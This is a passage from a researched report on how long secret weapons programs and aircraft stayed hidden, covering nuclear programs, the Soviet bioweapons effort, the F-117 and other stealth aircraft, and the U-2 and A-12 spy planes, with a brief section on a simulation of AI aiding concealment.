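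Intelligence services often have good reasons to wait before exposing a secret weapons program. The CIA and Britain's MI6 had agents inside the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuges and a bomb design to Libya. According to Hansen, they held back until they could protect their sources and be sure of catching the whole network. In October 2003 they arranged the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli, and that December Libya announced it would give up its program. Israeli intelligence had strong reasons to watch Libya but didn't know about the program until the announcement.

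Fordow also shows how much can stay hidden after a site becomes famous. BBC's *Damaged or destroyed* (2025) calls it "probably the most spied-on place on the planet". Yet when American aircraft bombed it in June 2025, satellite photographs of the craters revealed little about the centrifuge hall, which is thought to lie 80 to 90 meters underground. According to a leaked American assessment, the strikes set Iran's program back by months rather than years, a conclusion labeled "low confidence". Trucks had lined up at the site shortly before the attack, and analysts could not say what they had taken away or where.

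### Which signs give a nuclear site away?

Making the explosive material is the hardest part of a nuclear weapons program to hide, and how hard depends on the method. The National Academies compare plants that could each produce enough for about ten bombs a year. A plutonium reactor would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and satellites with infrared sensors could see it. A centrifuge plant would need about 10,000 machines, 10,000 square meters of floor space and only 0.3 megawatts of electricity, and from outside it would look like any large commercial building.

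Another sign is krypton-85, a radioactive gas released when used reactor fuel is dissolved to extract the plutonium. It is very difficult to trap, and detectors can pick it up more than 100 kilometers downwind in stable weather. Centrifuge plants, by contrast, can have extremely low emissions. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium by wiping a plant's walls with filter paper, but they need to know which building to visit.

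Finished weapons are even easier to hide. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds, and detectors can pick up their radiation only within about 100 meters, or less if the owner shields them. The National Academies conclude that the surest way to find such a store is through someone who knows about it. They estimate that even an experienced nuclear state would need several hundred workers to run a secret production program, and any one of them could expose it.

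Purchases abroad can reveal a program before it has any buildings to photograph. Israel's purchase of heavy water from Norway helped expose its program, and the Khan network's shipments helped expose Libya's. North Korea's centrifuge plant at Yongbyon had neither the heat nor the distinctive shape of a reactor. Outsiders saw it in November 2010 because North Korea invited a group of American experts, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, to see about 2,000 centrifuges in a modern hall.

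### Seeing a site and knowing what it is for

In the spring of 1974, American analysts knew about drilling at Pokhran, in the Indian desert, but thought the Indians were looking for water or oil. India tested a nuclear device there on May 18.

The United States did better at detecting India's next two rounds of preparations for nuclear tests. In 1982 India's foreign secretary learned on a visit to Washington that the Americans knew about preparations for two more tests, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi canceled the tests. In 1995 American intelligence again spotted preparations, and the ambassador's warning, followed by a telephone call from President Clinton, helped stop the testing.

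By 1998 India knew which nuclear test preparations it had to hide. Its teams buried cables, spread camouflage nets and worked at night or when no satellite was overhead. According to Hansen, they returned their vehicles to the same parking places each morning so that successive satellite photographs would match. Indian diplomats assured the Americans that no tests were planned, and the explosions on May 11 took Washington by surprise. India's nuclear capability had been public for 24 years, so it had to hide only the timing of the tests, and only for a few weeks.

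Syria hid its reactor in the eastern desert inside a false outer shell, with no cooling tower or visible power lines. American intelligence watched the site closely but maintained that Syria had no nuclear weapons program until 2007, when Israel's Mossad supplied photographs from inside the building showing Syrian and North Korean scientists at a reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on September 6 that year. American officials were then sure that it had been a reactor, but had only "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons program. *Cloak and stagger*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, complained that embarrassment over Iraq had made the agencies too cautious.

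*Article Review 119* (Bakich, 2019) describes a similar explanation by the political scientist Cullen Nutt. Nutt argues that an intelligence agency demands more proof after a false alarm and less after missing a real program. The Americans had wrongly accused Iraq in 2003, while the Israelis had missed Libya's program. Both had much the same information on Syria before the photographs, but Israel pursued it harder. Bakich doubts that the rule holds generally. The CIA had also failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, so by Nutt's logic it should have been quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, yet it stayed skeptical. If Nutt is even partly right, how long a nuclear site stays secret depends on the last mistake made by the agencies watching it, which the government hiding the site can hardly plan for.

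### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program larger than most of the nuclear programs in the table. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and then expanded its work on them. Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, an organization founded around 1973 that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. Estimates that include the military laboratories reach about 60,000.

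An accident nearly exposed the program within a few years. On April 2, 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Reports reached the West through Russian émigrés, and in March 1980 the US government publicly asked Moscow for an explanation. Many Western scientists found the story about the meat plausible, and Soviet doctors still won support for it when they presented it in the United States in 1988.

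The best evidence on the accident emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the Soviet account credible, led a team that worked out where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line. Meat from a market would not have spread the disease in that pattern.

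A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, exposed the program. He directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and contacted the British during a trip to Paris in October 1989. The program he described was far larger than Western analysts had assumed. Britain and the United States privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, the following spring. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the program had existed and that the military had caused the outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

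Biopreparat's real purpose stayed secret for about 16 years. Rival governments had suspicions during that time but no inside account, and the official admission came about 19 years after the program began. The work was easier to hide because equipment for growing anthrax looks like equipment for making vaccines and gives off no unusual heat, and because even a small amount of anthrax is militarily significant. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, yet no senior member defected until 1989, which suggests that a closed society can offset much of the risk of leaks from a large staff.

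### How often do intelligence agencies get nuclear programs wrong?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how well intelligence agencies usually perform, because failures attract more attention than correct estimates. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, searched government archives to compare how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his calculations, British and American estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of the continental European services were wrong half the time.

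When the agencies were wrong, they usually underestimated a country's progress. Good Authority reports that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and that the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 was a rare exception. This is compatible with high overall accuracy. If an agency got 50 of 1,000 estimates wrong, about 45 would be too low and 5 too high. Accuracy may also be high partly because many of the questions were easy, since most countries in most years were not building a bomb.

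The comparison found that larger and more complex programs were harder to judge, especially in countries that also produced nuclear energy. Programs that relied on imports were also harder to judge, although one might expect their purchases to provide evidence. British and American intelligence watched Pakistan buy much of its equipment but still underestimated its progress. International inspections improved the estimates, even where inspectors saw only declared sites, because their presence made secret work nearby more difficult.

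Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied the narrower question of whether American analysts could tell which countries intended to build a bomb. The sample was close to 200 assessments from 1957 to 1966, and nearly 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s, when Israel was digging at Dimona, but highly accurate in the 1960s. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures. Secrecy that depends on rivals' ignorance may therefore weaken over time, even if nothing leaks.

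In *Seeking the bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2022) sorts states by how they pursued nuclear weapons. Some, like the Soviet Union, France and China, "sprinted" for the bomb without relying on secrecy to protect them from attack. Others, including Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, had a powerful friend that tolerated the program. States with neither advantage had to hide, which Narang considers very risky because most of them get caught. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Taiwan were all caught. An informant inside Taiwan's program helped the United States shut it down in 1988. South Africa is the only hider known to have finished its bombs, which makes one success in these five cases.

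### What the inspectors missed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives inspectors a legal right to look for diverted nuclear material, and Baker reviewed how well this has worked. Seven states without nuclear weapons pursued them while belonging to the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb while still a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had one.

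Under the original rules, states declared their nuclear facilities and the IAEA checked them. Inspectors had little power to search for undeclared facilities, and they missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. They also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. North Korea was the exception among these seven countries, because the first inspections there showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

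The most alarming failure was in Iraq, which responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of its Osirak reactor by building secret enrichment plants while inspectors continued to visit its declared sites. Iraq might have succeeded if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. After its defeat, inspectors with much wider powers, helped by a defector, found giant electromagnets for separating uranium isotopes. Hardly anyone had been looking for them, because the United States had stopped enriching uranium this way after the 1940s and considered the method obsolete.

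The shock led to the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that requires states to declare more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit other locations at short notice. Baker found no known major failure under the protocol, but it has had few real tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program with the protocol in force, and inspectors detected undeclared activities there, partly through tips from other governments. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

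The record may omit programs that nobody found, but Baker gives two reasons to think there are few. A state that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige eventually has to let others know about them, and a new government may reveal what the old one hid. De Klerk's government, for example, revealed the bombs that earlier South African governments had ordered.

### Could AI make nuclear programs easier to hide?

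AI could help a state hide a bomb program by replacing some of the specialists whose recruitment, travel or defection might expose it. It could also help intelligence agencies search satellite images and trade records for signs of one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) uses a computer simulation of this contest to explore assumptions, not to forecast outcomes.

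In the model, detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20, reflecting a widespread view that the detectors are now ahead. The concealment score rises quickly at first and levels off at 120, because even with perfect advice, building a bomb takes uranium and machinery. The detection score makes two modest jumps, in years three and seven, because governments tend to upgrade their methods after a crisis. The gap between the scores determines the chance that an attempt to build a bomb goes undetected.

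The simulation ran for ten years at three speeds of AI progress:

| Scenario | Doubling time for concealment technology | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 33% |

These figures assume that states attempt a secret program about once every 20 years, however easy hiding becomes. If more states try because hiding is easier, the expected number of undetected attempts in the transformative scenario rises to 1.44, with a 76 percent chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog also tested a large, early investment in detection. It removed almost all the risk in the limited scenario and halved it in the disruptive one, but in the transformative one the figure fell only from 0.40 to 0.39.

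The direction of these results is more informative than the numbers. One attempt every 20 years averages to half an attempt per decade, and the chance of detection in the model is always at least 10 percent. The first set of results therefore could not exceed 0.45, and the transformative scenario's 0.40 is close to that limit. The rate of attempts is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog support it partly by counting the clandestine efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024. They found four, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about one every 17 years.

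## How long did stealth aircraft stay hidden?

The F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, stayed officially secret for ten years. The US Air Force gave Lockheed the contract to develop it in November 1978 and acknowledged its existence in November 1988. But *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) reports that the Soviet Union had learned of American stealth research from American trade magazines by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies. Even so, about three decades passed before another country flew its own stealth fighter.

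### Why a photograph gives so much away

A radar sends out radio waves and detects those that bounce back. Stealth weakens the returning waves, mainly through the shape of the aircraft and partly through coatings that absorb them. The aviation journalist Bill Sweetman explained in *What You Don't See Is What You Get* (1986) that ordinary aircraft make ideal targets because their flat sides and upright fins stand at right angles to the direction from which radar waves usually arrive. The F-117 has flat panels set at odd angles, which scatter the waves away from the radar. The later B-2 bomber uses curves to do the same.

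An object's radar cross section is a measure of how large it appears on radar. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of the aircraft's cross section, so halving the cross section shortens the distance by only 16 percent. In 1974 the Pentagon wanted to cut the detection distance to a tenth, which meant cutting the cross section to a ten-thousandth. A radar that could detect an ordinary fighter 200 miles away would then detect the new one only at 20 miles.

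A stealth aircraft avoids radar mostly through its shape, so anyone with a clear picture of one can measure the angles of its surfaces and estimate where the reflections go. They can learn much less from the picture about the coatings or how precisely the panels fit together. The Air Force therefore guarded the shape. When it first showed the B-2 to reporters on November 22, 1988, it let them view the aircraft from only one angle, according to Aviation Week's *1988*.

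### The F-117 from prototype to combat

Aircraft are harder to hide than underground centrifuge halls because they have to fly in the open. Even so, the F-117 flew for more than seven years before the US government officially acknowledged it.

| Date | Event | Years since Lockheed's contract |
|---|---|---|
| December 1977 | Have Blue, a smaller demonstrator, makes its first flight | 1 year before |
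| June 18, 1981 | The F-117 makes its first flight | 2.6 |
| October 26, 1983 | The first unit is ready for operations | 4.9 |
| Late 1985 | The United States tells Britain about the aircraft | 7 |
| July 11, 1986 | An F-117 crashes in California | 7.6 |
| November 10, 1988 | The Pentagon acknowledges the aircraft | 10 |
| December 19, 1989 | The F-117 sees combat in Panama | 11.1 |
| April 21, 1990 | The Air Force shows it to the public | 11.4 |

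Secrecy tightened as the technology began to look promising. The research was at first classified only as Confidential, but it became a special access program in 1976. According to a history written by participants and published by Pioneers of Stealth, William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, then ordered preliminary design work on a fighter and told the Air Force to "make the program black".

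Lockheed built two Have Blue demonstrators, each about 40 percent smaller than the F-117. The F-117 workforce grew from about 75 people to a few thousand, and some 500 suppliers contributed parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992). Every worker needed a security clearance, which took several months. Those still waiting worked in a shop called "the icebox", where they made parts that did not reveal what the company was building.

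The Air Force based the aircraft at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada. Lockheed's new fighters arrived at night inside cargo planes, and in the early years work often began an hour after sunset. Pilots lived near Las Vegas, flew to the base on Mondays and came home on Fridays. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes Colonel Al Whitley, the first operational pilot to fly the F-117, watching the television news with his wife on the evening the government acknowledged the aircraft. She had known for five years not to ask where he went. The unit also flew the A-7, an older attack aircraft, so that its pilots could practice in daylight and claim to be testing electronics.

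Secrecy also restricted how the Air Force could use the aircraft. According to Richelson's (2013) collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, the Air Force nearly sent the F-117 to bomb Libya in 1986. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that the plane existed, and it was not sent.

### What the press got right and wrong

Reporters knew that a stealth fighter was coming before the first unit was ready. The government had announced stealth technology in 1980, though it spoke of a bomber. In May 1983 a *New York Times* article, *Stealth Technology*, mentioned reports that the Air Force was also developing a fighter. Three years later Sweetman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the Pentagon was hiding at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters and refusing to admit the plane existed.

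A crash near Bakersfield, California, in July 1986 drew more attention. The Air Force declared the site a national security area and would not say what kind of aircraft had crashed. Soon afterward, the *Washington Post* quoted unnamed defense sources saying that about 50 stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the real number. Within days, the *Sacramento Bee* described the base at Tonopah.

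The press was much less successful at working out what the F-117 looked like. In August 1985 American intelligence agencies produced a Top Secret estimate of how the Soviets might react to stealth. Richelson found that one of its drawings came from *Aviation Week*, whose artist had guessed at the fighter's appearance and drawn it very inaccurately. He suggests that the Air Force may have kept its data even from American intelligence analysts. Published figures for the B-2's radar cross section were no more reliable, ranging from 5 square meters to a millionth of a square meter. According to Westwick, the CIA did not entirely mind such reports, because they made it harder for Soviet analysts to judge what the aircraft could do.

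Sweetman's May 1986 article is probably the best choice for the first credible public report. It correctly described a Lockheed strike fighter that the Pentagon would not acknowledge, although it overstated the number of aircraft. By that measure, the aircraft stayed hidden from the public for seven and a half years, but its shape stayed hidden for ten.

The cover story eventually helped outsiders learn about the program. A second F-117 crashed in October 1987, and an A-7 crashed soon afterward. Reporters found that the A-7's pilot was from the same unit as the pilot killed near Bakersfield. Since that unit appeared to have the only A-7s left in the active forces, several experts worked out that stealth pilots were using them to practice by day.

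### Why the Air Force acknowledged it in 1988

By November 1988 the Pentagon thought too much information had come out to justify the cost of hiding the whole program. The *Tonopah Times-Bonanza* reported the news under the headline "Surprise, Surprise—It Exists". An Associated Press story in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Wraps Off, Stealth Joins Day Shift* (1988), called the fighter one of the military's "worst-kept secrets".

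Acknowledging the F-117 also let the Air Force fly it in daylight, which it was doing by mid-December. This mattered for safety. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) attributes the crashes in 1986 and 1987 mainly to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of the plane's position and motion. The F-117 had no second seat for an instructor, and the wing's commander said a pilot's first flight was much easier with a view of the ground.

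The Air Force withheld as much as it could about the F-117. It released one photograph, taken at an angle that showed the flat panels but not the full outline. Five months later, *Aviation Week* published a grainy telephoto picture that showed the outline, the sweep of the wings and the W-shaped rear edge, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*. Even in 1990, the crews of tankers refueling the F-117 on its way to the Persian Gulf did not receive its refueling data.

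The F-117 flew its first combat mission 13 months after it was acknowledged, so combat played no part in exposing it. The Los Angeles Times' *1st Combat for Stealth Fighter* (1989) reported that about six F-117s flew to Panama and evaded its air defenses. Two dropped bombs, one of which missed by 325 yards. The wing's own history, posted by GulfLINK (1996), says the raid did not test stealth because Panama had no radar defenses. The first real test came over Baghdad in January 1991.

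### Aircraft that never went to war

Two American stealth demonstrators stayed secret until years after their last flights. Tacit Blue, a Northrop design for watching battlefields from the air, flew 135 times between February 1982 and 1985. The Air Force presented it to the public in 1996. Bird of Prey, a McDonnell Douglas design, flew 38 times between 1996 and 1999. The Air Force declassified the aircraft's existence in 2002 because its design techniques had become standard practice.

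| Aircraft | First flight | Became public | Years hidden after first flight | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Blue | 1982 | 1996 | 14 | Announcement |
| Bird of Prey | 1996 | 2002 | 6 | Announcement |
| RQ-170 drone | Undisclosed | 2009 | Unknown | Photographs at a base abroad |
| Modified Black Hawk | Undisclosed | May 2011 | Unknown | Crash during a raid |
| F-47 demonstrators | 2019 | September 2020 | About 1 | Announcement |

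These demonstrators were far easier to hide than the F-117. Northrop built only one Tacit Blue, and it flew from Area 51, the restricted test site in Nevada. Neither program needed squadrons of pilots, a new base or weekly passenger flights for staff. The Air Force also didn't have to choose between using the aircraft and protecting the secret, as Weinberger did over Libya. Both programs stayed secret until officials decided that they no longer needed protection.

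### Exposed by deployment and loss

The RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone made by Lockheed Martin, became public because the Air Force used it abroad. Photographs from Kandahar airfield in Afghanistan circulated in 2009, and the Air Force confirmed the drone's existence that December. The Air Force did not disclose its performance or missions, which later included watching Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan.

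In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 and displayed it on television, apparently almost intact. Iran later flew drones with a very similar shape, and Israel shot one down in February 2018. These drones may not be as hard to detect on radar as the RQ-170, because the outline is the easiest part of a stealth aircraft to copy.

The helicopter used in the bin Laden raid was exposed even more suddenly. On May 2, 2011, American commandos flew to the compound in Black Hawks modified to be quieter and harder to detect. One crashed, and the commandos blew up most of it, but the tail survived outside the compound wall. Photographs of its unfamiliar shape soon reached aviation specialists. Nobody outside the program had publicly identified the type before. The United States has never said when it first flew, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it had stayed secret.

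The helicopter stayed secret until the raid had succeeded, so the secrecy served its immediate purpose. The lasting loss was control of the hardware, since Pakistan held the tail for about three weeks before returning it. Pakistan denied reports that it had let Chinese engineers examine the tail.

### The F-47 demonstrators

The experimental aircraft behind the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter, became known in stages. The first flew in 2019. In September 2020 Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, disclosed that a full-scale demonstrator had flown, but he did not name the manufacturer or describe the aircraft. A second experimental aircraft flew in 2022.

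In March 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Boeing would build the F-47. General David Allvin, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that experimental aircraft had flown hundreds of hours over the previous five years to prepare for it. The Air Force released artist's impressions of the F-47 but no photographs of the demonstrators. The existence of a demonstrator had stayed secret for about a year after its first flight, and its appearance had stayed secret for more than five years.

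On December 26, 2024, bystanders photographed two of China's newest combat aircraft, both tailless designs, flying in daylight over Chinese cities. More pictures followed in 2025. China had not announced either aircraft, but it may have wanted people to see them, since test pilots who need to hide an aircraft do not usually fly it over a city, where many people can photograph it.

### Did spies shorten the secret?

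The best-known attempt to sell stealth secrets to the Soviet Union failed. Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer with heavy debts, contacted Soviet officials in the United States in 1984. The FBI intercepted his approaches and sent two Russian-speaking agents in the officials' place. The FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004) describes three meetings at California hotels and motels that December. Cavanagh handed over manuals and blueprints he had carried out of the plant under his coat, and the agents arrested him after paying him $25,000.

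Cavanagh had told the agents that the information could save the Soviet Union "billions" of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Espionage*. He pleaded guilty in March 1985 and received a life sentence. The documents concerned the B-2 and never reached Moscow, so the case did not shorten the time either aircraft stayed secret.

Noshir Gowadia, another former Northrop engineer, did sell military secrets to China. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he received 32 years in prison for it, decades after he had worked on the B-2. He helped China design an exhaust to make a cruise missile harder to detect. The B-2 had been on public view for years by then, so the harm was that the United States lost control of a technique.

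China also stole data through computer networks. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) recounts Chinese intrusions in 2007, 2009 and 2011, all long after the F-117 became famous. Court cases and discovered intrusions cover only detected espionage, and the Manhattan Project shows how much can go undetected. Still, nothing in the public record suggests that a spy told Moscow more about the F-117's existence than it could learn from magazines.

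### Knowing about stealth and building it

An important part of the theory behind stealth came from the Soviet Union. In 1962 the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from the edges of an object. According to Richelson, Soviet officials neither classified the work nor used it. The US Air Force translated it in 1971. Northrop's engineers had requested the translation, and their rivals at Lockheed used it too, according to *#BookReview*, Hankins's review of Westwick's book on stealth. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works, which designed the F-117, called Ufimtsev's work the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth.

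Soviet analysts followed the American program closely. According to an August 1988 CIA memo described in The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, work by the reporter, Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet literature on stealth. Westwick credits Soviet strategists with seeing, earlier than the Americans, that stealth and precision weapons together would overturn old assumptions about how to fight.

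CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) was "certain" that the Soviet Union still had no stealth program in the 1970s, although it judged Soviet understanding of the theory to be comparable to that of the United States. It expected Moscow to put radar-absorbing coatings on existing aircraft during the 1980s, which could cut their frontal radar cross section to a tenth. Detection distance varies with the fourth root of the cross section, so the coatings would shorten it by only about 44 percent.

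Westwick's history helps explain why theory alone was not enough. American designers needed computers to calculate the reflections from a whole aircraft, and onboard computers to keep an unstable shape flying. They also had measurements from radar test ranges that the Pentagon had been funding since the 1950s. The Soviet Union lacked the flourishing high-tech industry that China has today.

Westwick emphasizes manufacturing. Kelly Johnson, the founder of the Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have copied the earlier SR-71 spy plane even with its blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium well enough. The F-117 was also hard to make. Its coatings changed with temperature and humidity, and a badly designed door or hinge could spoil its stealth. The four small air-pressure probes on its nose took about three years to design because the usual coating would not work on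 their tips.

Manufacturing better explains why copying was slow than why Moscow did not try in the 1970s, when need may have mattered more. American interest in stealth grew after Soviet-made air defenses shot down many American-made aircraft in Vietnam and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The Soviet Union had built those defenses, so it had less reason to look for a way around them.

American observers later overestimated how quickly the Soviets were catching up. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted* reported a 1986 claim by an industry newsletter that satellites had spotted what some analysts believed was a Soviet stealth prototype. The CIA's 1988 memo said that the Soviets "may be at the prototype stage". But in September 1991 the Soviet defense minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, named American stealth as a field in which others were "far ahead of us", according to Wavell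 Room. The Russian firm Sukhoi did not show a stealth fighter prototype until about 26 years after the F-117 entered service.

Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in March 1999, and Russia and China both examined the wreck, but neither caught up quickly. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) lists the wreck among several advantages for imitators, along with Ufimtsev's paper, books by American professors and Chinese espionage, but still calls the spread of stealth "exquisitely slow". *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons have become so complex that they are harder to imitate than weapons used to be, despite globalization and better communications. It compares China's stealth fighters with Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War.

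The United States was the only country with stealth aircraft for about 32 years, counting from Have Blue in 1977 to the first foreign prototypes around 2010. That is three times as long as the F-117 was officially secret. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011 and was in service by 2017. The 32-year figure may understate the American lead, because a foreign prototype with the right shape could still be easier to detect than an American aircraft.

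China may still misunderstand the American stealth capability it is trying to match. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a study by Major Derek Ecklebe, a fellow at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. He found that Chinese assessments of American stealth often differ from technical reality and from how the Air Force uses it. In his view, American success has depended on combining stealth with tactics and other forces, which a rival cannot learn from the wreck of one aircraft.

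## How long did spy planes and spy satellites stay hidden?

A spy plane or spy satellite has to pass over the country it watches, so the rival is often the first outsider to notice it. Soviet radar picked up the American U-2 on its first flight over the Soviet Union, in July 1956, but the American public did not learn what the plane was for until May 1960. The gap was decades long for satellites. Moscow could follow their orbits, but the satellites in this section that the United States has declassified stayed classified for 34 to 55 years.

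### The U-2: detected at once, secret for four more years

President Dwight Eisenhower approved the U-2 as a CIA project in November 1954. It was a jet with glider wings, built to photograph Soviet bases from about 70,000 feet, beyond the reach of the fighters and missiles of the time. The government kept the plane's purpose and true altitude secret, but not its existence. On May 7, 1956, the federal aeronautics research committee announced that the Air Force's weather service would use a new Lockheed aircraft to study the jet stream and cosmic rays at up to 55,000 feet.

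Very few Americans knew the purpose of the U-2 flights. According to an internal CIA history (1992), the agency's director, Allen Dulles, told two senators and two representatives, and no one else in Congress was officially told for four years. Inside the CIA, only people in certain jobs could see the photographs, so many analysts who could have used them never saw them. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison heavy bombers, but the first flights photographed nine bomber bases and found none. When the CIA lowered its estimates in November 1956 without naming its source, some members of Congress suspected the White House of understating the threat to save money.

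Eisenhower had expected the flights to be secret from Moscow too. The CIA had assured him that Soviet radar would probably miss the plane or detect it only intermittently. That assurance relied on a study of Second World War radars and on tests against American sets, which were worse than Soviet ones at high altitude. In May 1956 the CIA's scientific analysts concluded that "detection can therefore be assumed", but the project's leaders took little notice.

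Soviet radar detected the U-2 flights of July 4 and 5 but lost the planes around Moscow and Leningrad. The operators improved within days. On July 10, according to a declassified report posted by The Black Vault, they tracked a U-2 for 3,000 miles with only two short interruptions, and one of their altitude readings was off by only 100 feet. The same day, Moscow delivered a protest note that gave the routes of the first two flights but blamed a "twin-engine medium bomber". Eisenhower suspended the flights that evening.

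The project therefore stayed hidden from Moscow for about 19 months after its approval, and from the American public for almost five and a half years.

### Why Moscow kept quiet

The Soviet Union sometimes publicized American spying. In early 1956 the U.S. Air Force released 516 camera balloons to drift across Soviet territory. The Soviets protested loudly and showed captured balloons and cameras to the world's press, and Eisenhower soon canceled the project. In October 1958 they displayed another American balloon camera.

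The Soviet Union did not publicize the U-2 flights in the same way. The State Department printed the July 1956 protest in its public bulletin, so an attentive reader could have learned of the complaint, but the protest misidentified the aircraft. Moscow protested secretly after a flight that November. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* describes the Soviet complaints as made privately to American diplomats.

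Nikita Khrushchev kept quiet about the U-2 flights because he believed that the Americans were laughing at Soviet weakness and that complaints would only add to their enjoyment, his son Sergei writes in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. Eisenhower expected Khrushchev to raise the flights when they met at Camp David in 1959, but he did not. U.S. State Department historians agree that Moscow did not want to advertise that it couldn't shoot the plane down, and add that it had no definitive proof of whose plane it was. Sergei was writing from memory decades later, but Moscow's response to the balloons supports his account, because it publicized the equipment it had managed to capture.

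Soviet officers took the flights seriously despite the public silence. On April 9, 1960, a U-2 spent more than six hours over nuclear, missile and air defense sites. In *The U-2 Program*, Alexander Orlov recalls serving on the commission that investigated why nobody had stopped it. Many generals and other officers were penalized, but Moscow said nothing in public.

Eisenhower kept silent partly because he worried that Americans would be shocked to learn that their country was breaking international law. In July 1956 he said that Soviet protests were one thing, but "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another". The two governments helped each other keep the secret from the public, though they never agreed to do so. Some journalists also helped. Hanson Baldwin, who had argued in 1946 that no military secret keeps for long, found out about the U-2 in 1958, and the CIA persuaded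 the *New York Times* not to print the story.

On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. Khrushchev had wreckage, film and a living pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and he could expose the flights without admitting that his air defenses could not stop them. Washington announced on May 3 that a weather plane had gone missing. Khrushchev revealed the shootdown on May 5 but hid the fact that Powers had survived, and American officials repeated and embellished their story. Two days later he announced that he had the pilot. On May 11 Eisenhower confirmed that such flights had been going on for years and said that they protected the country against surprise attack. Two of his scientific advisers had proposed in June 1956 that the government respond this way if a plane was lost, but the CIA had kept the weather story.

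In 2013, the National Security Archive obtained a fuller version of the CIA's history of the U-2 program, which included the route of every U-2 flight over the Soviet Union. The United States had kept some of those routes classified for 57 years after Moscow listed them in a protest note.

### The A-12: an announcement that hid an aircraft

The CIA started looking for a faster successor to the U-2 less than two years after the plane's flights began. According to the CIA's *Archangel*, the advisory committee that helped choose the design met from November 1957 to August 1959. Lockheed won with the A-12, which could fly at three times the speed of sound and above 80,000 feet.

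The A-12's official first flight took place in April 1962. To keep air traffic controllers from talking about the plane, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration told his regional chiefs to have any sightings reported in writing, never over the radio. That June, an extra-wide vehicle carrying an A-12 hit a Greyhound bus. The project's managers quickly paid $4,890 for the damage to avoid explaining in court why the load was so wide. When an A-12 crashed in Utah in 1963, the press was told that it was an F-105, an ordinary fighter-bomber.

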